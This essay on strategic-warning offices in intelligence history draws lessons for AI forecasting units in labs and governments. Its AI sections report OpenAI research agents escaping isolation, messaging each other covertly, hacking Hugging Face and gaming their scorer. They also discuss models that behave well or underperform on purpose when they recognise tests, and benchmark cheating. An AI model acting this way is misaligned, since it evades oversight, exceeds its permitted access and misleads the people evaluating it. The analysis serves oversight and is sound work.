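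In 1979 the Director approved a plan to move two analysts and a clerk from the Strategic Warning Staff to the warning officer. Nearly two years later nobody had moved. The internal memos are unusually frank and were not meant for the public, but their writers were also asking for more staff for their own office. The memos are therefore more reliable on how many posts were empty than on where those posts should be.

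The post lasted until 2011, according to Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, but the reason for its closure is less certain. Around then, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, was shrinking his office by cutting functions that were neither core missions nor required by law or executive order, FAS reported in *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*. He had not yet given details, so we can only infer that the warning post was cut under this rule. If it was, it closed partly because it rested on a director's decision and not on a statute.

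### How an indicator list works

Warning analysts relied mainly on indicators, and their best-known teacher was Cynthia Grabo, a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its existence. *Warning Intelligence* draws on her 30 years as a strategic warning analyst. Her longer textbook was available only inside the government for many years.

Analysts start by asking what an enemy would have to do before it could attack. They use military doctrine, past wars and logic to list the steps, such as calling up reservists, moving ammunition forward and clearing hospital beds. Collectors then look for each step. A step on the list is an indicator, and evidence that the enemy has taken it is an indication. The list is useful because analysts write it in calm conditions. When a crisis comes, they already know what to look for and find it harder to explain away awkward facts.

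Proctor finds that writers on warning largely agree on what makes a good indicator. It should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. The last of these is often the hardest to satisfy. An indicator is unique if the enemy would take the step before an attack and not otherwise. One can measure this with a likelihood ratio:

*odds of attack after the indication = odds before × P(indication if an attack is coming) / P(indication if not)*

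Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack this month at 1 per cent. They expect to see troops near the border 90 per cent of the time before an attack and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. Troops are three times as likely to be seen there if an attack is coming, so a report of them raises the chance only to about 3 per cent. Three independent indications of the same strength would raise it to about 21 per cent.

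Analysts often misjudge whether reports are independent. A large military exercise, like preparation for an attack, moves troops to the border and ammunition to depots, and increases radio traffic. If an exercise explains reports of all three, an analyst who treats them as independent signs of an attack will badly exaggerate the danger. An analyst who has already decided that it is only an exercise can wrongly dismiss any number of reports.

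Grabo thought that warning had failed more often because analysts misread politics than because they lacked military evidence. An indicator list shows that an enemy could attack, but the enemy's leaders may not yet have decided to. A US task force said in 1992 that intelligence can't easily anticipate decisions that the people concerned haven't made. An enemy can also hide the steps on the list or stage them as a bluff. The method only works for a danger that somebody has already imagined in enough detail to write down its steps.

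### Every analyst's duty or a separate office?

When the warning post closed, its work fell to ordinary analysts. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who wrote a history of warning institutions, argue that the US agencies have since relied, mistakenly, on the idea that every analyst is a warning analyst. The idea predates 2011. *Strategic Warning* (Davis 2003), a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, already called it official doctrine at the CIA and in other agencies' analytic units.

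Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, makes the best case for leaving most warning to the regular units. Their analysts know the subject, have the databases and already talk to the policymakers who would have to act, while a separate office has to borrow all of this. The Strategic Warning Staff couldn't even borrow the people, which supports his case. The DIA's warning before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 supports it too. The agency began twice-daily special assessments of the Iraqi build-up near Kuwait on 23 July. Four days later, the Pentagon allowed the DIA's regional officer and regional analysts to tell the Kuwaiti ambassador unequivocally that Iraq was about to invade, which it did on 2 August. This is the DIA's account of its own success, but it does show regional specialists giving a clear warning several days ahead.

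Proctor argues for the other side on psychological grounds. Analysts need a settled idea of how their country or subject works to make sense of a stream of reports, but that idea makes it hard for them to take seriously a report that doesn't fit. People outside the unit don't have to defend its earlier judgements. The unit's incentives add to the problem, because its readers want to know what happened today and staff may win promotion by publishing often.

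Davis gives some of the best evidence against his own preference. He writes that CIA analysts kept a rough balance between immediate and longer-range warning at least through the 1980s. Staff cuts in the 1990s seemed to reduce the longer-range work much more, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 managers moved still more people to immediate threats. Managers can drop warning work without closing an office or telling anyone when it is only one of several duties.

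Some supporters of a separate office also claim that good warning analysts are a special kind of person. Proctor is unconvinced, because nobody has shown that the traits they list, such as initiative and a willingness to risk being wrong, differ from those of any good analyst. He thinks that almost any analyst could learn to warn, but that most ordinary units would not give them time to do it or reward them for it.

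The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Davis also wanted specialists who could issue independent warnings and temporarily take in analysts whose doubts had made them unpopular in their own units. Proctor would accept a mixed system in which a few people manage the warning work and can sometimes assign tasks to others. Gentry and Gordon also see promise in such hybrids, but Proctor cautions that they lead to disputes over responsibilities and often need more authority and access than any host organisation will give them. Nobody has compared the three arrangements by counting how many surprises each missed, so the case for a hybrid rests on experienced people reaching similar conclusions from different starting points.

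### Israel's devil's advocates

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, Shmuel Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes that Israeli intelligence watched these two armies most closely and had ample evidence of what they intended. He blames the surprise on a fixed belief, known in Israel as "the Conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had the weapons to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts therefore took the troop movements for an exercise.

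American intelligence officers could have corrected the Israelis but accepted their view and passed it back. The Israelis took this as confirmation, and so counted one opinion twice. An AI unit can make the same mistake when two institutes tell it that a model is safe and it doesn't notice that both relied on the same test.

A state commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, investigated the failure. It recommended removing the head of military intelligence and having other agencies develop their own research, so that the government would no longer depend on one assessment. Military intelligence also set up its review department, whose officers write papers arguing against the prevailing view. Israelis often call the department *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

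According to Bar, analysts normally start from reports and work towards a conclusion, which can't reveal a threat that nobody has reported. The devil's advocates instead started with a hypothesis, even a far-fetched one, and asked what signals would appear if it were coming true. The agencies also began to compete in challenging each other's assumptions. Bar thinks this improved the assessments, although he suspects that much of it was a contest for politicians' attention.

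On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the surprise attack of 1973, Hamas attacked from Gaza. Bar calls this a surprise from a known threat. Israeli agencies knew Hamas and Hezbollah in almost unprecedented detail, as shown by how quickly they went on the offensive afterwards. But that knowledge contributed too little to their judgement of what Hamas would do, and they did not give adequate early warning.

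The case shows that a standing office for dissent, even with excellent information, is not enough to prevent a disaster. It doesn't show that the review department was useless, since one terrible miss doesn't show how many smaller errors the department corrected over the years. Its officers may have shared the mistaken view in 2023, or they may have argued against it and lost. A founder who wants to copy the department should find out which, because the first problem would require different people in the department and the second a different relationship with the commanders above it. Experiments on devil's advocacy give a better idea of when the technique changes minds.

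### Are intelligence failures inevitable?

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Proctor names him as the author most often cited for the view that governments can reduce surprise but not eliminate it. Betts's first reason is that evidence before an event is ambiguous, and more evidence often means more noise. In September 1962, for example, American analysts made a reasonable but wrong judgement, based on Soviet habits, that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba.

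He also thought that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence, rather than from the people who gather or analyse it. Leaders are short of time and have policies to defend, and reorganising the analysts does not change that.

Betts's third reason is that each reform has a drawback. Suppose a warning unit examines 100 worrying signs a year, of which 5 are real. With a strict standard it might catch 4 of the 5 and raise 10 false alarms, while with a looser one it might catch all 5 but raise 29. Those 19 extra false alarms may lead readers to ignore the warning that matters. Similarly, colleagues can learn to discount a permanent devil's advocate's objections because objecting is that person's job.

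Finally, reforms lapse as the memory of the disaster fades. After the 1973 war, American agencies also tried to make devil's advocacy a regular part of analysis. James Marchio argues in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* that the years from 1972 to 1976 brought more innovation in analysis than any period before or since, but that many of the new practices disappeared. Officials had to rediscover them after the attacks of 2001 and the Iraq War. Marchio knew the later period at first hand, having worked in the office that drew up its standards.

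Davis starts from Betts's conclusion that no agency can foresee every attack, and argues that warning should be judged by the damage it helps to avoid rather than by the accuracy of its predictions. He separates tactical warning, which concerns a particular attack at a particular time, from strategic warning, which tells leaders that a kind of danger has grown and that they should prepare for it, even if nobody can say when an attack will come.

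This changes which subjects analysts choose. Davis would have them start with the dangers that would do the most harm, and ask officials what worries them most. For each danger, analysts first identify the assumption that makes it seem unlikely. If everyone believes a friendly government is safe because its army is loyal, they ask what would follow if public anger mattered more, or if junior officers shared it. They then look for events that could set off such a change, such as the exposure of a corrupt elite or a breakdown in the food supply. Finally, they choose signs to watch, perhaps the price of rice or the tone of sermons. The officials who would have to respond help choose these signs, so that a warning reflects some of their own reasoning.

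Davis's position is easier to defend because he accepts most of Betts's argument, but it has two weaknesses. Preparation costs money, and an analyst who warns only of a general danger can't say how much preparation is enough. Officials who help to choose the subjects may also steer analysts away from embarrassing ones. Davis acknowledges this risk, mentioning American experience over Vietnam and Central America, but he relies on leaders to enforce good conduct. By his own account, the US government received and believed a strategic warning before September 2001 and still did too little. Avoided damage is also very hard to measure.

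### The surprises that never happened

Research on warning makes warning offices look worse than they are. Ikani finds that it concentrates on isolated failures, and Proctor calls the lack of detailed study of successes a major gap. Historians know much more about Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War than about attacks that attackers called off because the target was prepared.

A warning office looks worse than it was when historians study only the attacks that took place. Suppose that enemies plan 20 attacks. The office foresees 15, and the government prevents 12 of those but ignores the other 3 warnings. The office has missed 5 of the 20 planned attacks, or 25 per cent. But it has missed 5 of the 8 that took place, or about 63 per cent.

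The bias affects explanations too. Studies of failure keep finding weak signals, bureaucratic delay and busy leaders. If the 12 successes had these problems just as often, the problems don't explain the failures, and removing them may achieve little. To find out, researchers would have to compare failures with successes, but many successes are secret or disputed. Davis cites American efforts to calm India and Pakistan in the early 1990s as a success, but nobody can be sure that there would have been a war without them.

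Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, identify another bias in the literature, much of which concerns the United States. Most of its core findings come from surprise attacks by states that were trying to deceive their victims. The literature is less useful for dangers that build up slowly or that nobody plans, which include many AI gains.

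Ikani's remedy is to grade each case on how well analysts understood the threat, how well the warning travelled through the organisation and how leaders received it, rather than label the case a success or a failure. A case can do well on one scale and badly on another. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015), for example, describes how American analysts warned in 1990 that Yugoslavia would break up and policymakers ignored them. These grades show where a warning failed, but they do not recover the cases that left no trace.

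### What a founder can take from this

The best-supported lesson is that a warning office should have its own posts and budget. Written records from the time show that one office with a staff of ten lost people because other agencies could stop sending them without consequences for themselves. This evidence comes from a single office, but the incentive is common, and an AI unit that borrows staff from a laboratory's research teams would face it too.

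There is also fair evidence that somebody outside the unit needs to revise the list of dangers regularly. American officials narrowed the list in 1975 and wanted to widen it six years later. In between, most of the alerts concerned places the staff had hardly covered. The 1975 directive provided for a working group to review the warning process at least once a year, so providing for a review isn't enough, and the reviewers also need the power to move people to a new subject.

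The evidence for a right to publish minority views is weaker. Critics of the Watch Committee had good reasons to want one, but its successor had that right and went into decline anyway, and nobody showed that its judgements were better. A unit should probably still have the right, because the drawbacks are small. A permanent devil's advocate is harder to assess, because the best-known example preceded a catastrophe and any errors it prevented can't be observed.

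None of these cases shows that a government with a warning office suffers fewer surprises than one without. An AI unit could help answer that question by keeping better records than its predecessors. With each warning, it could record what it expects to happen if the host does nothing, and then what the host does. In five years, somebody could use these records to study surprises that the warnings may have prevented, as well as those that happened.

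## How does the position of AI labs and governments differ from that of intelligence agencies?

American and Israeli warning officers watched foreign armies that tried to hide what they were doing. A unit inside an AI laboratory watches a model that its own employer is building and hopes to sell, and it can test that model immediately. Private companies hold most of the information a government unit needs, and they are neither its enemies nor its subordinates.

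The intelligence column below draws on the history of warning offices. The other two columns draw on events of 2025 and 2026, except for the last two rows, which mostly come from reasoning about incentives.

| | Intelligence agency | Unit in a laboratory | Unit in a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it watches | Foreign states and armed groups | The host's own models, and rivals' | Models made by companies at home and abroad |
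| Who holds the information | The adversary | The host, spread over many teams | Developers, cloud companies, network owners |
| Who might hide it | The adversary | Colleagues with a product to ship; perhaps the model | Developers with trade secrets; foreign states |
| How fast it changes | Months or years to build forces, days to attack | Weeks between internal models | As fast as in the laboratories, but visible months later |
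| Who receives the warning | Presidents, ministers, commanders | Executives and the board | Ministers, regulators, operators of vital systems |
| What the host gains by hearing it | Time to defend itself | Time to add safeguards and avoid an accident | Time to protect the public |
| What the host loses by hearing it | The cost of mobilising, perhaps for nothing | Sales, if it delays a release; its lead over rivals | Money, and goodwill in an industry it wants to grow |

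### The Hugging Face breach

A unit inside an AI lab should be hard to surprise, because it can repeat a test with a larger budget, read a model's written reasoning and look up when the next training run will end. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the growing automation of AI research as unlikely to catch developers off guard, but it is referring to a gradual change that developers could track. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how a developer can still miss what its own models are doing.

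In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran copies of a model as agents, each working on its own task. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One team noticed both in late May. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team repaired it and cyber tests resumed, but the people leading the response did not know that the agents had found a way to leave each other messages.

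The agents soon set up another one, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July over odd activity on its internal network, and its investigators linked it to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

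Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. One of them, observed in late May, came about six weeks before the break-in, which would have been plenty of time for a company that could switch the agents off. One team had information that another needed, so this looks like a failure of explicit warning inside a single firm, a kind of failure that intelligence historians would recognise.

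An AI lab can also go back and measure an indicator it failed to watch, then watch it next time. No historian of the 1973 war can do this. OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to cheat and to contact other agents had become more common as training went on. It had tuned its monitors with hindsight, so this doesn't prove that the monitors in use in June would have raised an alarm.

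Outsiders have less complete information. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the breach, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the late-May observation.

### The R&D Automation Index

Some of the most useful indicators exist only inside AI labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. In September 2026 the company published an indicator that might show this, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's research and engineering is done by its model Claude.

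The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measure from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task and rated them monthly. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, lists the share of work at level 4 from March to August 2026 as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 per cent. No task reached level 5.

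A unit inside Anthropic that had these figures each month would have seen the share quadruple between April and May, while everyone else saw the whole series at once in September.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. When the company compared them with ratings by its staff, the two matched exactly 59 per cent of the time and were within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two members of staff rating the same task matched exactly only 35 per cent of the time. The models' agreement with staff is respectable, but the 26 per cent depends on the line between levels 3 and 4, so an error of one level can move a task in or out. A later model might also rate its own work more generously, which would raise the index even if nothing else had changed. A unit that relies on such an index should use one fixed version of the model for every month's ratings and have people check a sample of tasks near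 that line.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. METR tried to measure the speed. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

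The unreleased models mattered a good deal to this finding. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate from benchmark scores rises from about 1.7 times in an earlier system card to about 1.9 with the newer internal models included. Someone who saw only public models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos. Many well-informed outsiders had expected a slower pace. According to Globaia, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project had given a pace this fast less than a 4 per cent chance three months earlier.

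Being inside also brings in a lot of poor evidence. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This need not contradict METR's estimate. If half the time it takes to improve a model is staff work and the other half is waiting for computers, then making the staff 12 times faster speeds up the whole by

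*1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85*

But people are poor judges of how fast they work. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

### What the developer stands to lose

Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. A finding that it has reached the threshold therefore requires the company to commit money and attention, and could be awkward as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

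In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

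Anthropic invited METR in and gave it the private report, and it thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it would be unfair to call this concealment. But when the evidence is within a few per cent of a threshold, somebody has to decide which side to report, and here Anthropic, as the host, made that decision about itself. An intelligence agency's host has no comparable reason to prefer one reading of an enemy's troop numbers, although it may have a policy to defend.

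The public still can't check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This concern is more than an excuse, because a warning that teaches rivals how to speed up could bring the danger closer. Intelligence agencies face a similar dilemma, because publishing a warning can reveal a source.

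Access also didn't remove the ambiguity. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial-looking task or a file named after a known benchmark. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If it changes how the model behaves, the test result no longer predicts the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

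Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in a fraction *f* of ordinary tasks, but recognises a fraction *r* of tests and behaves well in all of those. The tests will show a rate of

*f × (1 − r)*

If a model takes a forbidden action 1 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test (*f*), but recognises 90 per cent of tests (*r*) and behaves well in them, a thousand tests will turn up about one forbidden action instead of ten, and the model will seem ten times safer than it is. Running ten thousand tests would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong rate. Similarly, if a model does badly on purpose when it recognises a test of a dangerous ability, the unit would miss a gain that has already happened.

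METR raised the concern, in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, that evaluation awareness could weaken assessments of the model's behaviour, according to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. In the Hugging Face breach, which is better documented, awareness made behaviour worse. The agents knew they were in a test and reasoned about how it would be scored. OpenAI found that many had the required answer days earlier but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

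Models also cheat, which pushes scores up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate. A unit should therefore read a sample of both passes and failures before it treats a score as an indicator. It can also compare test behaviour with records of the model's everyday work inside the company, where the model is less likely to treat a task as a test. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to those records, can make that comparison.

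### What governments can see by invitation

Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the American and British institutes assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking models that developers used internally. Since then, some developers have voluntarily shared more or plan to do so. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four that opened their best internal models to METR, a private body, also gave it the models' unedited reasoning and non-public information about the pace of progress. Anthropic plans to take in embedded evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

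METR's figures give a rough idea of how far behind a government falls without such access. In early 2026 the best public models could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 per cent reliability, while METR thought the developers' internal models could probably manage 3 to 4 hours, according to Metavert. At the recent pace of one doubling in task length about every 129 days, a government that tested only public models was about four to six months behind. This estimate is very uncertain, since METR's range for the public models alone ran from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes.

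RAND has run exercises in which people play senior American officials in an AI crisis. In one scenario, rogue AI agents carry out a huge cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs, in which players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. It also notes that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks, and probably help from the laboratories to interpret it.

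*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another scenario, in which an American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players in six runs had to decide whether to believe the company. A government unit therefore can't assume that developers understate their capabilities. A company that fears regulation has a reason to play down a gain, but one that wants money or electricity has a reason to play it up. These exercises are evidence of what experienced people think they would need, but they don't show whether it would work.

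### What the law adds

Some governments no longer depend entirely on invitations from developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes "systemic risk". A forecaster at the Commission's AI Office could therefore hear of a large training run before it ends. The developer must also test the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test such models itself and fine developers. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also agree to estimate when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built.

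It is less clear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The Act's duties fall on developers that place a model on the EU market, but according to its preamble, those duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was meant only for internal use.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, is more useful here because it requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries give a forecaster in that office a regular view of internal models, although the developer writes them. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident mostly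 covers deaths and injuries, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk, so a breach that physically harmed nobody might not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

A reporting deadline starts only when a developer knows, or at least suspects, that an incident has happened. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Even New York's deadline would not have made the disclosure any earlier, because the delay was in noticing the incident. Incident reports will help forecasters count problems and spot patterns. The regular summaries are more promising for earlier warning, but none of these laws requires monthly scores from unreleased models.

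### DeepSeek, foreign models and open models

None of these arrangements helps much with a foreign developer that stays out of the host country's market. With such developers, the government unit's position is closest to that of a traditional intelligence agency. The best-known case is the DeepSeek surprise of early 2025.

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, argues that signs of DeepSeek's progress were publicly visible. Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, mentioning its large office and its pursuit of AGI. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's abilities. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, offered China's largest subsidies for computing power, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used the company's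 chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

Most of these were poor indicators. Plenty of start-ups get glowing profiles and big offices, and other firms in the city could get the subsidies too, so none of this would have singled out DeepSeek. The technical reports about its models were much better evidence. American agencies may also have known more than they said, since much of their work is secret.

Langan Riekhof and Lin thought that this case did not surprise most AI researchers, but The Cipher Brief says it surprised many leading American developers. They could both be right if researchers knew that the company was good but not that it could match leading models so cheaply. In that case, closer contact with researchers would have alerted officials in Washington to the company but not to its low costs.

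Intelligence officers had to clear bureaucratic hurdles before they could talk to American firms, because the rules treated such conversations as intelligence collection. A civilian unit might be able to simply call an AI lab, which is a reason to place at least part of the forecasting work outside the intelligence agencies.

R1 was also an open model, and secrecy about an open model ends on the day it is released. Any unit can then test it without permission, but a dangerous result comes with no lead time because nobody can recall the model. Warning has to come from watching the closed models that open ones tend to follow.

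The gap between the best closed and open models changes over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the top closed model's lead at 0.5 per cent in August 2024 and 3.3 per cent in March 2026, on a leaderboard where people vote between two answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and DeepSeek's 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 per cent of the time. But these preferences are weak evidence of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, so for those a unit should use a measured lag such as Lyptus's 5.7 months.

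The hardest case is a foreign model that its developer never releases. Analysts can't download it or use the law to get access, and the developer or its government may be hiding it. They then have to rely on chip purchases, recruitment, electricity use and secret sources.

### Which intelligence lessons carry over?

The advice about posts, budgets and records applies almost unchanged to AI units, because it concerns how large organisations treat small offices. The habit of asking whether two reassuring reports share a source also applies. There is now direct evidence from OpenAI that someone must collect what different teams notice. The people who repaired the system there in July didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May.

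Indicator lists need more adaptation. Grabo's analysts could often count an enemy's forces but had to guess what its leaders would decide. A laboratory's unit can ask its executives what they plan to do, but neither it nor they know what the next model will be capable of. The unit should therefore spend less effort than they did on reading intentions and more on measuring abilities. It should also review its list every month or so. American officials took six years to decide that the Strategic Warning Staff was watching the wrong places, which would be too slow for AI, where Anthropic's index went from 1 to 26 per cent in five months.

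The role of devil's advocate should also change, because a dissenter in a laboratory can often run an experiment, whereas an Israeli review officer could only write a paper. The dissenter therefore needs a budget of computing time. When a model may have recognised that it was being tested, the dissenter should first ask what the result would have looked like in that case.

Secret collection is the core of an intelligence agency's work, but it has no role in monitoring the models of the organisation that hosts the unit. A government that used it on domestic developers would probably do harm, because they could withdraw any voluntary access they give beyond what the law requires. Secret collection is still necessary for closed foreign models, where the old problems of deception and uncertain intent also remain.

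The history of intelligence agencies is least useful to a forecasting unit whose parent organisation profits from the events the unit warns about. An army may get a larger budget when an enemy mobilises, but it doesn't earn money from the enemy's weapons. When an AI lab's model turns out much stronger than planned, the lab has a more valuable product, but its own safety framework may require it to delay selling that product.

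## From whom should the unit be independent, and what does independence cost?

A unit most needs independence from the people who would lose money, votes or reputation if it gave a warning. In a laboratory these are usually the executives who decide on releases, and in a government they may be politicians who have promised not to hold the industry back. No unit can be independent of everyone, because it needs others to provide funding and data, but its host can make it independent in some respects and not in others.

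### Six powers a host can grant or keep

Independence consists of control over which questions the unit studies, what data it sees, how it words its findings, who may read them, its budget, and whom it hires or dismisses. A host that keeps even one of these powers can often stop a warning. For example, OpenAI's one-week limit on the outside study of the Hugging Face breach meant that an honest report could still leave out the warning signs of late May.

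When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic kept a different power, the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". In exchange for accepting redactions, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made them and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

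Wording matters most when a finding is close to a threshold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both phrases fit an estimate just below two, but readers of "not yet" may assume that the threshold is still some way off.

A host that controls the unit's budget and appointments can also influence it more slowly. Without disputing any finding, it can shrink the unit the next year or appoint a more agreeable head.

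### Kent and Gates

Intelligence officers have argued since the 1940s about how close analysts should be to policymakers. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, set out the problem in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). Analysts need to be close enough to policymakers to know what they are trying to decide, but not so close that they begin to share the policymakers' hopes and lose their objectivity. Kent became associated with keeping analysts at a distance, although he also worried that they could become irrelevant.

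Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1982 to 1986 and the agency itself from 1991 to 1993, thought irrelevance was the more common failure. He wanted analysts to meet their readers often, know their agendas and write for the decision they faced that week. He also thought analysts were better placed to deliver bad news if the policymaker knew and trusted them.

Gates's own career became the main evidence for the other side. At his confirmation hearings in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union to suit William Casey, the director he had served. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him 64 to 31. A few months later he spoke to the agency's analysts about how to guard against politicisation, so he evidently accepted that many of them were worried about it.

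Neither side has measured whether closeness makes analysis less accurate. They may also be talking about different parts of independence. Gates's case for closeness is strongest for choosing questions and delivering answers, where the reader's needs should count, while Kent's case for distance is strongest for the answer itself. For example, a minister can reasonably ask for a forecast of cyber ability by March because the budget closes in April, but shouldn't see a draft that says 40 per cent and ask whether 25 would be fairer.

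A forecasting unit can test for this kind of influence more easily than Kent or Gates could. Its staff can record their probabilities before and after meeting the decision-maker. If the probabilities regularly move towards what the decision-maker would like, without new evidence, the unit is too close to the decision-maker.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

The Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) is the State Department's intelligence office. It has a few hundred staff, many fewer than the CIA, and its head reports to the Secretary of State. In an October 2002 joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. INR disagreed, and wrote that the known activities did not add up to a compelling case.

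The CIA thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. INR accepted the Energy Department experts' view that the tubes were poorly suited to this, and thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets. It also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa highly dubious. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

INR had several of the powers listed above. It saw much the same intelligence as the larger agencies, it could put its own wording into the joint document, and neither the CIA nor the Pentagon could dismiss its analysts. But it couldn't decide what the public read. The CIA's unclassified version came out a few days later and reduced the disagreement on the nuclear programme to phrases such as "most analysts". Congress voted to authorise the war on 10 and 11 October. The government did not release INR's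 text until July 2003, four months after the invasion began.

The dissent therefore did not change the main decision, though it had some effect inside the department. When Secretary of State Colin Powell was preparing his February 2003 speech to the UN Security Council, INR's analysts marked about three dozen claims in the drafts as weak. His staff removed or altered most of them but kept the claim about the tubes.

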